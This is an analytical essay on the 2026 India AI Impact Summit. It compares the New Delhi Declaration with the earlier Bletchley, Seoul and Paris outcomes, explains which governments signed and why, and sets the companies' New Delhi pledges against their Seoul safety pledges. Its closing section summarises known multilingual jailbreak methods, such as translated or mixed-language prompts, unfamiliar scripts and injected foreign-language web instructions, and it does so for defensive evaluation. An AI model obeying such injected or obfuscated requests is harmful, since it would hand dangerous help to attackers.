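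Kratsios's speech is more consistent with the US signature than it first appears. The declaration does not use the word "governance", sets up no new authority and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". The Council of the EU had circulated practically the same wording on 10 February, so Kratsios presumably knew what his government was about to endorse. He also told the plenary that Washington wanted other countries to adopt American standards and "governance models", so he objected to international control, not to rules as such. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) recounts how Vice President J.D. Vance used the Paris summit to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity", an aim the New Delhi text suits quite well.

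Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, based partly on Kratsios's remark that both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks are a necessity. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States refused the Paris Statement, which was also non-binding. Something else must have changed, either in the text or in relations with the host.

The New Delhi Declaration meets all but one of the conditions Washington reportedly set for the Paris text. Besides objecting to mentions of existential risk and the UN, Washington wanted the Paris text to leave out the environmental impact of AI, according to a report in the Times. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cites the report in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, and adds that many observers attributed the eventual US refusal to sign partly to language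 about diversity and inclusivity. The Paris Statement had "Inclusive and Sustainable" in its title, but neither adjective occurs in the New Delhi Declaration. One section of the Declaration does acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources. Either Washington had dropped its condition on the environment by 2026, or it didn't mind the subject when the remedy was more efficient AI.

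American relations with India had also improved. During the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, which Fortune described as a significant warming after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil. This gave the United States a good reason to sign India's undemanding declaration. Outsiders cannot tell whether it mattered more than the declaration's wording.

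### The United Kingdom

British ministers explained several times in 2025 why the UK had refused to sign the Paris text. Vallance (2025) said in a February written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the text lacked practical clarity. In a July letter to another member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025) said that the lack of clarity was about global governance, and that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Clark (2025) told Parliament in March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that British negotiators had pushed for wording that balanced opportunity with security, but that the parties could not agree on every part.

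By these standards the New Delhi Declaration is no better. It does not address global governance or mention national security. Its closest phrase to national security, "security in AI systems", more naturally refers to protecting the systems than to protecting a country from what people do with them.

The British government does not appear to have explained publicly why it signed this time. Before the summit, it gave its aims as growth, jobs and better public services in *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). At the plenary, the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, thanked India for building on the momentum of Bletchley Park and said AI must get "safely into the hands of as many people as we can". He does not mention the declaration in Digital Watch's transcript.

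The UK may have followed Washington, since both governments refused to sign in 2025 and both signed in 2026. Many commentators had already explained the Paris refusal as an attempt to stay on good terms with the new US administration and avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* doubts that account and looks for domestic causes. A domestic goal could also have encouraged the UK to sign in 2026, because Lammy spoke of making the UK the fastest adopter of AI in the G7 and the declaration was about adoption. A more charitable reading is that the 2026 text could not be unclear about global governance because it did not attempt it. Clark had also promised that the UK would be "an active and eager participant in all future AI Summits", so a second refusal would have been awkward for the country that started the series. The reasons ministers gave in 2025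 would not have led anyone to expect the UK to sign in 2026.

### China

China also signed, with much less publicity. Chen Jiachang, its vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary directly after Kratsios and praised open-source AI. According to IAPS, he also promoted closer cooperation on governance and the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own proposal for international rules. Perrigo (2026) therefore slightly overstated China's absence in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* by calling it "all but absent" from the summit, as did the British trade body techUK, which called it largely absent in *Key Outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* (2026).

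Still, the Chinese delegation was smaller and made fewer announcements than in Paris, where China had launched an association for AI safety and development with some fanfare. IAPS suggests that this may be partly because the New Delhi summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. It also mentions earlier reports that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion. Neither explanation implies that China objected to the text.

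China argued for more global governance of AI and the United States rejected it, yet both signed. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". All three could sign because the declaration leaves open whether AI needs more global governance, so their signatures don't show that they agree on it.

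### Was safety language the price of a long list?

India may have left out the earlier safety language to get more signatures. This explanation assumes that India wanted as many endorsers as possible, that some of them would have refused a text with that language, and that India would otherwise have included it.

There is good evidence that India wanted a long list of signatories. "We are just trying to maximize the number", Vaishnaw said on 20 February, according to Arab News. At a briefing that day, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he compared his total with the 60 or so signatures for the Paris text. However, the wording was already settled, so India did not change the text to gain the late signatures, and any changes made in return for support must have come before 10 February.

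It is less clear that safety language would have put governments off. About 60 signatories had accepted "safe, secure and trustworthy" in Paris. The UK had wanted more about security, so a stronger text might have pleased it. Some of the 41 newcomers may have been reluctant to take on commitments they had not helped make, but none is reported to have objected. The remaining candidate is the United States, whose vice president had said in Paris, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". The evidence there is mixed. The reported American conditions concerned existential risk, which is only one part of safety, and Brookings points out that federal guidance from April 2025 asks agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Washington could probably have accepted the word "safe", but a paragraph on catastrophic harm, like the one at Bletchley, would have been much harder for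 it to accept.

If India made concessions to gain signatures, it made them mainly for that of the United States. Without the United States, the list would still have had 91 entries, far more than in Paris. But Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier systems are developed in the United States, a little in China and "basically nowhere else". A host could reasonably make a concession for the American signature that it would not make for a dozen others.

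The weakest premise is that India would otherwise have included the language, since it may never have sought to. In a statement before the summit, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN said that for billions of people the central question was no longer whether AI frameworks exist, but "whether AI is delivering outcomes that matter". Singh and colleagues likewise describe the summit as prioritizing questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not. A host with these priorities would have needed little American pressure to leave out risk thresholds or the testing of frontier models.

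The rival explanation doesn't easily account for the missing adjectives, though. India's own working group had "safe" in its name, and the absence of "inclusive" is even harder to explain. Perrigo reported that posters across Delhi declared that for India, AI stands for "ALL INCLUSIVE", and Singh and colleagues list inclusion as the subject of one of the seven working groups. The corresponding section of the declaration is headed "Access for Social Empowerment". India seems unlikely to have dropped its own slogan unprompted, and many observers thought language about inclusion had put Washington off in Paris. The wording was probably negotiated, and "safe" may have been removed in the same way.

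Both explanations are probably partly right. India probably gave up some words it would have been happy to use, but it had never planned to restate the Bletchley and Seoul promises, so it had no need to trade them away.

The unpublished earlier drafts would settle most of these questions. If they contain "safe" and "inclusive" but nothing on thresholds or safety institutes, the combined account is right. If they cite the earlier commitments, India gave up much more. Written comments from the delegations, or a negotiator's recollections, could show who asked for each change. Without such evidence, the Geneva summit will provide a rough test. If the Swiss hosts propose a text that acknowledges severe risks and the United States signs it, American objections will be a less convincing explanation for the New Delhi text, unless US policy has changed by then.

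## Why the agenda moved to development, inclusion and diffusion

India treated AI as a tool for development long before it hosted the summit. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper for an Indian defence think tank, cites the 2018 national AI strategy, which had the slogan "AI for All" and concentrated on health care, farming, education, cities and transport. The summits had also been moving away from frontier risk since Seoul. As host, India set up working groups and online platforms and produced documents to support the newer subjects, and it assigned safety to one of the seven groups.

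### Three sutras and seven chakras

The summit had three themes, which India called sutras, Sanskrit for threads or short guiding statements. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government paper dated eight days before the opening, defines them. "People" means AI that protects rights, improves access to services and spreads its benefits fairly. "Planet" means energy-efficient AI and uses of AI that help address climate change. "Progress" means economic growth through innovation, training and higher productivity.

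Seven working groups, called chakras after the Sanskrit word for wheel, were responsible for turning these themes into practical results. India chaired every group alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Each group produced at least one document or platform, and governments could endorse several of these separately from the Declaration. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian policy institute CPPR, calls this a modular, opt-in approach. Most of the endorsement figures below come from it.

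| Working group | Main products | Reported endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | Principles for skilling and reskilling; a workforce playbook | 24 countries (principles) |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI | 20 countries and UNICEF |
| Safe and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons; guidance note on AI governance | 22 countries (guidance note) |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | No figure |
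| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI; an infrastructure playbook | No figure |
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI; the MAITRI platform | 22 or 25 (Charter) |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | No figure |

Singh and colleagues give 25 endorsers for the Charter and CPPR gives 22. Both could be right, because only the higher figure includes international organisations. Either way, roughly four times as many governments and organisations signed the Declaration as endorsed any of these documents. Most signatories had therefore not endorsed the Charter, which helps to explain why the Declaration uses the cautious phrase "take note of" when it mentions the Charter.

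The Charter is a voluntary framework for wider sharing of AI resources, meaning computing power, data, models and skilled people. It comes from the group on AI resources, chaired by Saurabh Garg, the senior official at India's statistics ministry, who discussed it in a Carnegie India podcast, *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?* (Singh and Garg, 2026). More than 30 countries took part in the group and raised similar concerns: a few places have most of the computing power, good data is hard to get, and many countries depend on foreign platforms. MAITRI is a platform meant to connect governments and researchers to these resources, so that each country does not have to start from scratch.

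The Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the results, the partners and what another country would need to copy the project. One entry is Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African countries with a similar legal tradition are now trying out. Singh and colleagues, whose institute helped build the Commons, suggest adding projects that failed or harmed their users. Those entries would be more useful for safety than the successes, because governments considered monitoring harms and incidents together in the Seoul Statement of Intent, and a record of successes can't be used for that.

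### The Safe and Trusted AI working group

The Press Information Bureau describes this group's focus as trusted AI systems based on "transparency, accountability, and shared safeguards for innovation". The group was to strengthen governments' capacity to govern AI and help them learn from one another. The description does not single out the most capable models.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired the group with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He described its work in another podcast, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026; automatically generated transcript). Only governments and international organisations had seats. By his account, the three chairs sometimes discussed mechanisms and wording but never disagreed about substance, and all thought regulation should not stifle AI adoption.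 Japan had joined both the Bletchley statement on testing and the Seoul plan for a network of institutes. If Ravindran's recollection is right, Japan did not press for either in this group, where they would have fitted best.

The guidance note lists the issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. It draws on India's own AI governance guidelines, which a committee under Ravindran had drafted, and covers "enablement", such as training people and providing computing power, as much as regulation. Ravindran said that almost none of the 22 countries would have supported a prescriptive text. Such a note could help a ministry write its first AI policy, but it would not include instructions for handling a model that can help someone build a weapon.

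Ravindran rejects the view that the summit sidelined safety. He estimated that more than 60 per cent of its events and discussions dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". The podcast's episode notes give the figure as 60 per cent on "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration", omitting access. Critics say access replaced safety, so an estimate that includes both cannot settle the dispute. Still, attendees evidently discussed safety more than the Declaration suggests. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, an attendee's account for an association of privacy professionals, describes so much emphasis on cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to Bletchley.

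### One repository under two names

The "AI Safety Commons" that Singh and colleagues mention and the Declaration's "Trusted AI Commons" are the same project. The working group held an official event in Chennai on 11 December 2025. Its programme, IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), lists a keynote, a panel and a closed roundtable on the "AI Safety Commons". The programme describes a possible repository of datasets and benchmarks, tools and frameworks, best practices and governance protocols, with a focus on the Global South. This matches the Declaration's description of its Commons almost item by item, and both come from the same working group and chair.

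India's IT ministry also used the older name in a statement about an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", quoted in New Kerala's *India's AI Safety Push* (2025). The draft declaration that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026 already has the new name, so the change happened within those two months. The host also adopted the new name outside the Declaration. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, includes a "Framework for the Trusted AI Commons".

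India was less consistent about the group's own name. The Press Information Bureau still wrote "Safe and Trusted AI" on 8 February, two days before the EU circulated a draft headed "Secure and Trusted AI". India's list of outcomes also includes an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which is probably the unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform" in the Declaration. India kept using "safe" and "inclusion" in its own publications even though the agreed text did not include them, which makes it more likely that other governments wanted those words out of the Declaration.

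The Commons could have been renamed for a different reason. Ravindran said in June 2026 that "trust is broader than safety", because people must also be able to see that an AI system is safe. On that view, the new name covers everything the old one did. But he was defending the summit's general approach and did not mention the Commons' earlier name.

Four months after the summit, the repository was not yet in use. Ravindran said the organisers had started gathering material and would announce the Commons soon, and that he understood India would host it. The OECD had agreed to point its users to the contents. But governments had not committed enough money for the Commons to develop tests itself, so it would begin by collecting other people's work. Ravindran hoped it would later direct research towards whatever was missing.

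### India's argument, and the objections to it

Indian officials and advisers start from the fact that most countries use frontier models but do not build them. Ravindran counted two countries that control the most capable ones and said that India had to "rely on someone else's frontier model". A government in that position has little say in how companies train a model, but it can decide where hospitals and schools use it. It may also gain more from such decisions than from trying to catch up. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Indian policy school Takshashila Institution, welcomed the emphasis on diffusion because the long-term economic advantages of a general-purpose technology come from its spread.

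Frontier safety still matters to countries that use frontier models but don't build them, because a new pathogen or an attack on banking software can cross borders no matter who built the model behind it. These countries arguably need outside testing more than the countries that build the models, since they have fewer ways to find out what a model can do before people start using it. A host that wanted to speak for these countries could have asked for the test results that governments at Bletchley had planned to share with them.

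Developments after the summit strengthened the objection. By June 2026, models could find software flaws and exploit them in several steps without human help. Ravindran called this unexpected, and alarming for anyone complacent, although he thought defenders could use the same tools to repair their software. He expected governments to negotiate over access to the most powerful models and said he had no good answer for how India should secure it. In September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the Indian government to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies.

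Indian officials also present exclusion from AI as a harm in itself. At the opening, Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted to "democratise" the technology and "make it accessible to all", Global Government Forum reported. If AI can bring a diagnosis to a village without a doctor, people there are worse off each year they wait. Ravindran argued that a conversation with such countries should not start with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI".

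Ravindran gave no source for the one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe and seems to have meant it as a caricature. If the number were right, better clinics would deserve more of the ministers' time. But the governments at Bletchley were also worried about much more than extinction. A biological attack could kill a great many people without threatening the species, and it could do the most damage where hospitals are weakest.

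Some of the exclusion is political. At the launch of a research network on AI safety in the Global South, Kenya's ambassador Philip Thigo called the network "timely but also late" because Global South countries had been left out of safety discussions, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*. National e-Governance Division's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, an official account of another session, describes how developing economies could shape the rules together and avoid remaining "rule-takers". The complaint is justified, since none of the ten countries behind the Bletchley statement on testing and the Seoul plan for a network is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The obvious remedy would be to open those arrangements to more countries, but the Declaration does not mention either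 arrangement.

Wider access can also spread the danger. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can take them back, and users can remove many of the safeguards. Ravindran considers open-source models a net benefit for safety, though he acknowledged that they would make the "side effects" of frontier AI difficult to control. Lele and Pradhan recall that some people already wanted to restrict the release of powerful models at the time of Bletchley, while the open-source community replied that leaving AI to a few profit-making companies could be just as harmful.

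Much of the dispute is about timing. Ravindran wants to encourage deployment in the Global South and work out the necessary guardrails "as that deployment happens". This is reasonable when mistakes are local and a government can correct them, as with a farming app that gives bad advice about sowing. It works poorly for harms that nobody can undo, which is why the Bletchley participants wanted tests before release as well as after.

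The argument about language is the strongest of the three because it is about safety itself. Digital Watch reports that Abhishek Singh, head of the government's IndiaAI Mission, pointed out that developers mostly assess models with English-language benchmarks, although India alone has 22 official languages. A model that answers a medical question safely in English may get it wrong in Tamil. Ravindran added that, besides the missing tests, people lack a clear idea of what safety means in poorer countries. The companies' promise in New Delhi to test across more languages addresses part of this concern.

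Testing models in more languages would also help with severe risks. Suppose a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but gives the answer in a language its developers hardly tested. Anyone in any country could then get the answer with a translation program. India could with good reason have presented multilingual testing as an extension of the Bletchley work on dangerous capabilities.

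Technical tools alone will not protect people either. In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, called the working group's technical approach necessary but too narrow, because trust also depends on institutions, law and politics. For example, a health ministry can use a benchmark to find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Bengali, but it still needs the authority to take the chatbot out of service.

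India makes a good case for adding development, access and languages to the agenda, but a much weaker one for leaving out frontier risk. Ravindran himself objected to a focus "exclusively on safety", which the summit series had given up well before New Delhi. The title of the Seoul leaders' declaration already included innovation and inclusivity alongside safety.

### Rights and power

The Declaration contains as little on human rights as on frontier risk. In its paper for the summit, India promised AI that "safeguards rights" under the theme of People, and transparency and accountability under Safe and Trusted AI. The final text from its Ministry of External Affairs contains none of these words, nor does it mention privacy or discrimination. A government that uses facial recognition against its opponents could sign the Declaration without embarrassment, and the broad appeal to "the public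 interest" would give critics little to hold that government to.

Other critics doubted that wider access would give poorer countries real influence. Shortly before the summit, Deccan Herald's *AI summit democratisation must mean power not just access* made that objection in its title. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, saw a continuing trend of Global South countries offering their resources, land and populations to help others scale up AI. They found this trend particularly stark in Pax Silica, the American-led semiconductor alliance. On this view, diffusion may benefit the companies that supply AI more than the countries that receive it.

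Civil society groups had little chance to change the Declaration. They had no seats in Ravindran's working group, although they could attend its public events. The wording had been final for at least a week when a coalition that included the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held a roundtable on AI governance from the South on 18 February. IT for Change's *AI Governance from the South* says the roundtable took place on the sidelines of the summit.

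These critics and the people who worry about catastrophic risk often compete for attention, but the Declaration disappointed both for a similar reason. Protecting rights and testing frontier models would each require governments to restrain a ministry, a police force or a company, but the Declaration deals almost entirely with things that governments and companies can offer one another.

### What India inherited from Paris

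Much of the new agenda was in place a year earlier, at the Paris summit. Singh and colleagues write that Paris added the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure, which correspond closely to two of India's themes and to its working group on AI resources. Lele and Pradhan think the earlier Seoul summit had already diluted the focus on safety by adding other subjects.

India bears some responsibility for the agenda it inherited from Paris, since it co-chaired that summit. Modi announced the Indian summit there, according to IIT Madras (2025). There is little public evidence of how far India shaped the Paris text, so its part in the earlier shift remains uncertain. The new direction suited India. At Bletchley it had spoken about both frontier risks and AI's potential to transform public services, and in New Delhi public services became the main subject.

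India's most important change was to focus the summit on the use of AI. Development was the purpose of almost every working group in New Delhi, after being one of several concerns in Paris. India also produced more for governments to use or join, including the two Commons and the Charter, and it opened the summit to the public. Brookings puts attendance at 300,000 and Singh and colleagues put it at about 600,000, compared with about 150 at Bletchley. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's secretary, described this openness as a deliberate effort to democratise the summit.

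India's text also dropped human rights, inclusivity, the word "safe" and the references to earlier summits, all of which the Paris text had kept. Other governments may have asked for some of the cuts, but India, as host, endorsed the final text.

### What official statements can prove about intent

The speeches and papers show how India wanted others to see the summit. They are better evidence of India's real aims where they match what it did over a long period, as they do on development. India's interest in health care and farming was already in its 2018 strategy, more than five years before the Bletchley summit, so it cannot have invented that interest as an excuse for avoiding frontier safety.

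The officials' statements about safety are a poor guide to the summit's outcome. Before the summit, the IndiaAI Mission presented safe and accountable AI as a central focus, and Krishnan warned of concentration and misuse, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks*. Vaishnaw told the opening session that countries "must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks", but the Declaration does not contain the word "risk". The statements do not show whether the officials meant what they said and lost the argument in the negotiations, or wanted to reassure an audience that expected to hear about safety.

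India also had financial interests that a host would be unlikely to mention in such speeches. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment around the summit, mostly in data centres. Singh and colleagues list $110 billion from Reliance Industries, $100 billion from Adani Enterprises and a $15 billion AI hub from Google. A government courting AI companies has a reason not to dwell on the dangers of their products. No official has said on record that this influenced the agenda, and India's interest in development is much older than the pledges. If the investment mattered, it probably affected how firmly India spoke to the companies more than which subjects it chose.

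The summit's design is better evidence of India's intentions than the speeches. Because governments could endorse documents separately, India could have invited a willing minority to sign a paper on risk thresholds or testing frontier models. The Charter and the guidance note were each endorsed by little more than twenty countries, so a safety paper would not have needed American support or reduced the number of signatures on the Declaration. No title on IndiaAI's list of outcomes refers to risk thresholds or frontier model testing, although the list includes a document on AI and child safety. Foreign objections may explain why particular words are missing from the Declaration, but the lack of even an optional paper on severe risks more likely reflects India's own priorities.

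## Company safety pledges from Seoul to New Delhi

Companies made promises at both summits, separate from the governments' declarations. In Seoul they promised to control severe risks from their most capable models. In New Delhi they promised to publish figures on how people use AI and to test it in more languages. At least seven companies have signed both pledges. No company withdrew the Seoul pledge in New Delhi, but the minister who announced the new pledge did not mention it.

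### What the companies promised

Under the Seoul pledge, which AGORA reproduces, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model throughout the model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains how it will keep each risk below its threshold and what it will do if a model comes too close. If no safeguard is good enough, it does not develop or release the model. The company publishes all this in a safety framework and explains what role outsiders play in assessing the risks.

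Suppose a company decides that none of its models may guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It asks biologists to test a new model, and they find that it comes close to doing so. The company adds filters to block such requests, and the biologists test again. The company can release the model if the filters work, but it has promised not to if users can still get around them, however much the model cost to build.

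Under the first part of the New Delhi pledge, companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated data on AI use so that governments can see how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. According to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group, the figures are due by the next summit. The second part covers testing across languages and cultures. The Indian IT ministry, quoted by Global Government Forum, describes companies and governments working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. Companies keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and evaluation methods.

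| Point | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Use of AI, and its performance across languages and cultures |
| Testing | Throughout a model's life, including before release | In more languages and real settings, by methods the company chooses |
| Limits on risk | Each company defines what is intolerable | None |
| If the risk is too high | No development or release | No provision |
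| Publication | A safety framework, by February 2025 | Aggregated data on use, by the next summit |
| Outsiders | Companies explain their role and share more detail with home governments | Companies and governments develop tests together |

The main difference is that keeping the Seoul pledge may one day require a company to give up a product, while a company can keep the New Delhi pledge in full without delaying a release. Good tests in dozens of languages do cost money, however.

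However, the Seoul pledge is weaker than it looks because each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is understandable in a competitive market, but it makes OpenAI's commitment depend on what the least careful developer does.

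It is also debatable whether the New Delhi testing pledge concerns safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy's account, describes the pledge as extending safety testing to other languages, while the ministry's wording is about whether AI systems work well for people who do not speak English. The two kinds of testing overlap, but a company that tests only for usefulness would not find out whether its model gives dangerous help in Tamil.

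### Who signed which pledge

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in Seoul. The UK government emphasised that they came from China and the Middle East as well as the United States. More companies have since joined, bringing the total to 20. The government's page on the commitments records additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

Thirteen companies signed in New Delhi, according to Singh and colleagues. The Asia Group names eleven of them.

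| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, NVIDIA, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| New Delhi only | BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket |
| Neither (examples) | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |

The Asia Group does not name two of the companies, and identifying them could change the table slightly. Mistral AI may be one of them, since its chief executive gave a keynote speech in New Delhi.

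The four Indian companies made no promise about severe risks at either summit. This matters little for now, because their models are well behind the frontier. But Sarvam AI presented a model with 105 billion parameters at the New Delhi summit, and DGA Group reports that Sarvam intends to build frontier models that rival those of global companies. The Seoul commitments were open to new signatories, so India could have encouraged its developers to join.

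Neither pledge covers the Chinese developers in the last row. This is a larger gap, because they build some of the most capable models that anyone can download.

### Replaced, extended or ignored?

The New Delhi pledge does not replace the Seoul commitments, which have no end date, so the seven companies that signed both are still accountable for both. The new pledge does not build on the Seoul commitments either, and its organisers made no reference to them.

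India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the new pledge on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript, Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he spoke of "inclusive and responsible AI" and of a perspective on AI governance led by the Global South, but did not mention Seoul, severe risks or safety frameworks. He introduced "two significant commitments" but read out four, the last three of which were versions of the same promise about languages. The heads of companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then joined him and Prime Minister Narendra Modi on stage, but did not speak.

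Of the governments at the summit, South Korea came closest to confirming the Seoul promises. Its science minister spoke in the plenary about moving from commitments to action but did not ask the companies for anything. No company is reported to have told the summit that its Seoul promises still stood.

IAPS calls the New Delhi pledge a retreat from the Seoul commitments, which fairly describes what companies were asked to announce. But it would be wrong to infer that the companies had abandoned their frameworks, since several were still revising them.

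Expert reactions were mixed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune, "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign." He hoped for a process that would end in binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, complained to the magazine that risks from child safety to loss of control had come up constantly "in the corridors" but were missing from the official outcome. DGA Group also heard a lot about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control at side events but very little in the leaders' public discussions.

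Russell and Brakel disagree less than they seem to. Russell welcomed the fact that there was a pledge but said nothing in favour of its contents, which Brakel objected to. Russell's hope that voluntary pledges could lead to binding rules is more doubtful than Brakel's objection. Pledges could lead to such rules if each were more precise than the last, but the second dropped the subject of the first.

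### Have the companies kept the Seoul promises?

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 is the easiest to check. The second International AI Safety Report, from early 2026, counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. This figure shows that the practice continued, but because it includes updates to older frameworks, it doesn't show how many companies met the deadline.

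At the end of 2025 METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, listed published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It listed none from 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu AI. IAPS wrote after the New Delhi summit that several signatories had yet to publish a framework.

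The eight include the largest company in South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the best-known AI developer in France, which hosted the next one. Neither host seems to have had much influence over its own national champion. The omission is less serious for Inflection AI and 01.AI, which have largely stopped training the most capable kind of model, than for Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which still compete near the frontier.

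All seven companies that signed both pledges had published a framework, so India could have asked them to reaffirm the Seoul promises without embarrassing any of them. The Indian signatories, however, would have had to write their first frameworks.

A published framework can still be poor. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

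These scores partly reflect a strict standard. Industries such as aviation had decades to develop their methods, and nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate the chance of an engine failure. But most of the companies did not say which capabilities would make them pause development, although they had specifically promised to. This was one of the most common gaps, and it means outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

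The remaining Seoul promises are harder to check, and IAPS finds that companies have been uneven on transparency and outside evaluation. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published the model's safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The text partly supports both sides, because companies promised "public transparency" but set no deadline for it. The summits had no body that could settle the dispute.

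### What has followed the New Delhi pledge

The deadline for companies' usage data is the Geneva summit in 2027, so no company is late. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers that the OECD runs for the G7.

Some signatories were already publishing such data before the pledge. Anthropic has released reports on how people use its Claude models since February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT conversations in September 2025. The pledge mostly confirms existing practice for these two, but it will have achieved more if companies that have published little, including the four Indian ones, release their own figures by the Geneva summit.

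Work on the second part has begun, though mostly on how to test. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic announced evaluations for local needs with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. Microsoft's research arm surveyed existing tests. According to *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026), the survey found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and that few tests are tailored to the setting where people will use the system.

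Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and universities, call the pledge a massive step forward but worry that companies will treat it as a formality. Translation alone is a poor way to adapt a test. In their example, tuberculosis is common in India but rare in much of the West, so an American health test translated into Hindi may leave out questions about symptoms and treatment that Indian patients would ask. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, avoided this problem by developing tests with Indian community health workers, who know which words patients use and how long an answer they want.

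Bhatia and colleagues also want people outside the companies to run the tests, or at least to see the results. Some companies give researchers access, but they choose which researchers get it. The New Delhi pledge is flexible about methods and does not change this.

The most important follow-up for safety came in July 2026 from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) applies the idea of multilingual testing to the dangers covered by the Seoul pledge. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum cites the New Delhi commitments as recognition of the gap it wants to close.

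The Forum notes that developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mainly in English. Attackers can translate a forbidden request, mix two languages in one prompt, or write a language in an unfamiliar script so that a filter misses the words but the model can still interpret them. They can also hide instructions in a foreign-language web page that an AI agent will read. The Forum cites tests led by Singapore's safety institute in which protection against such tricks was consistently the weakest safeguard, especially in languages other than English.

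The Forum recommends measuring uplift, which means how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Testers have to measure this separately for each language. If the open web contains little about a weapon in Swahili, a model's answer in Swahili may help a Swahili speaker more than the same answer in English would help an English speaker. Testers therefore need to know what a person could find by searching in each language. They also need native speakers who are experts in fields such as virology, and few people are both. Export controls can further limit who may see the test questions.

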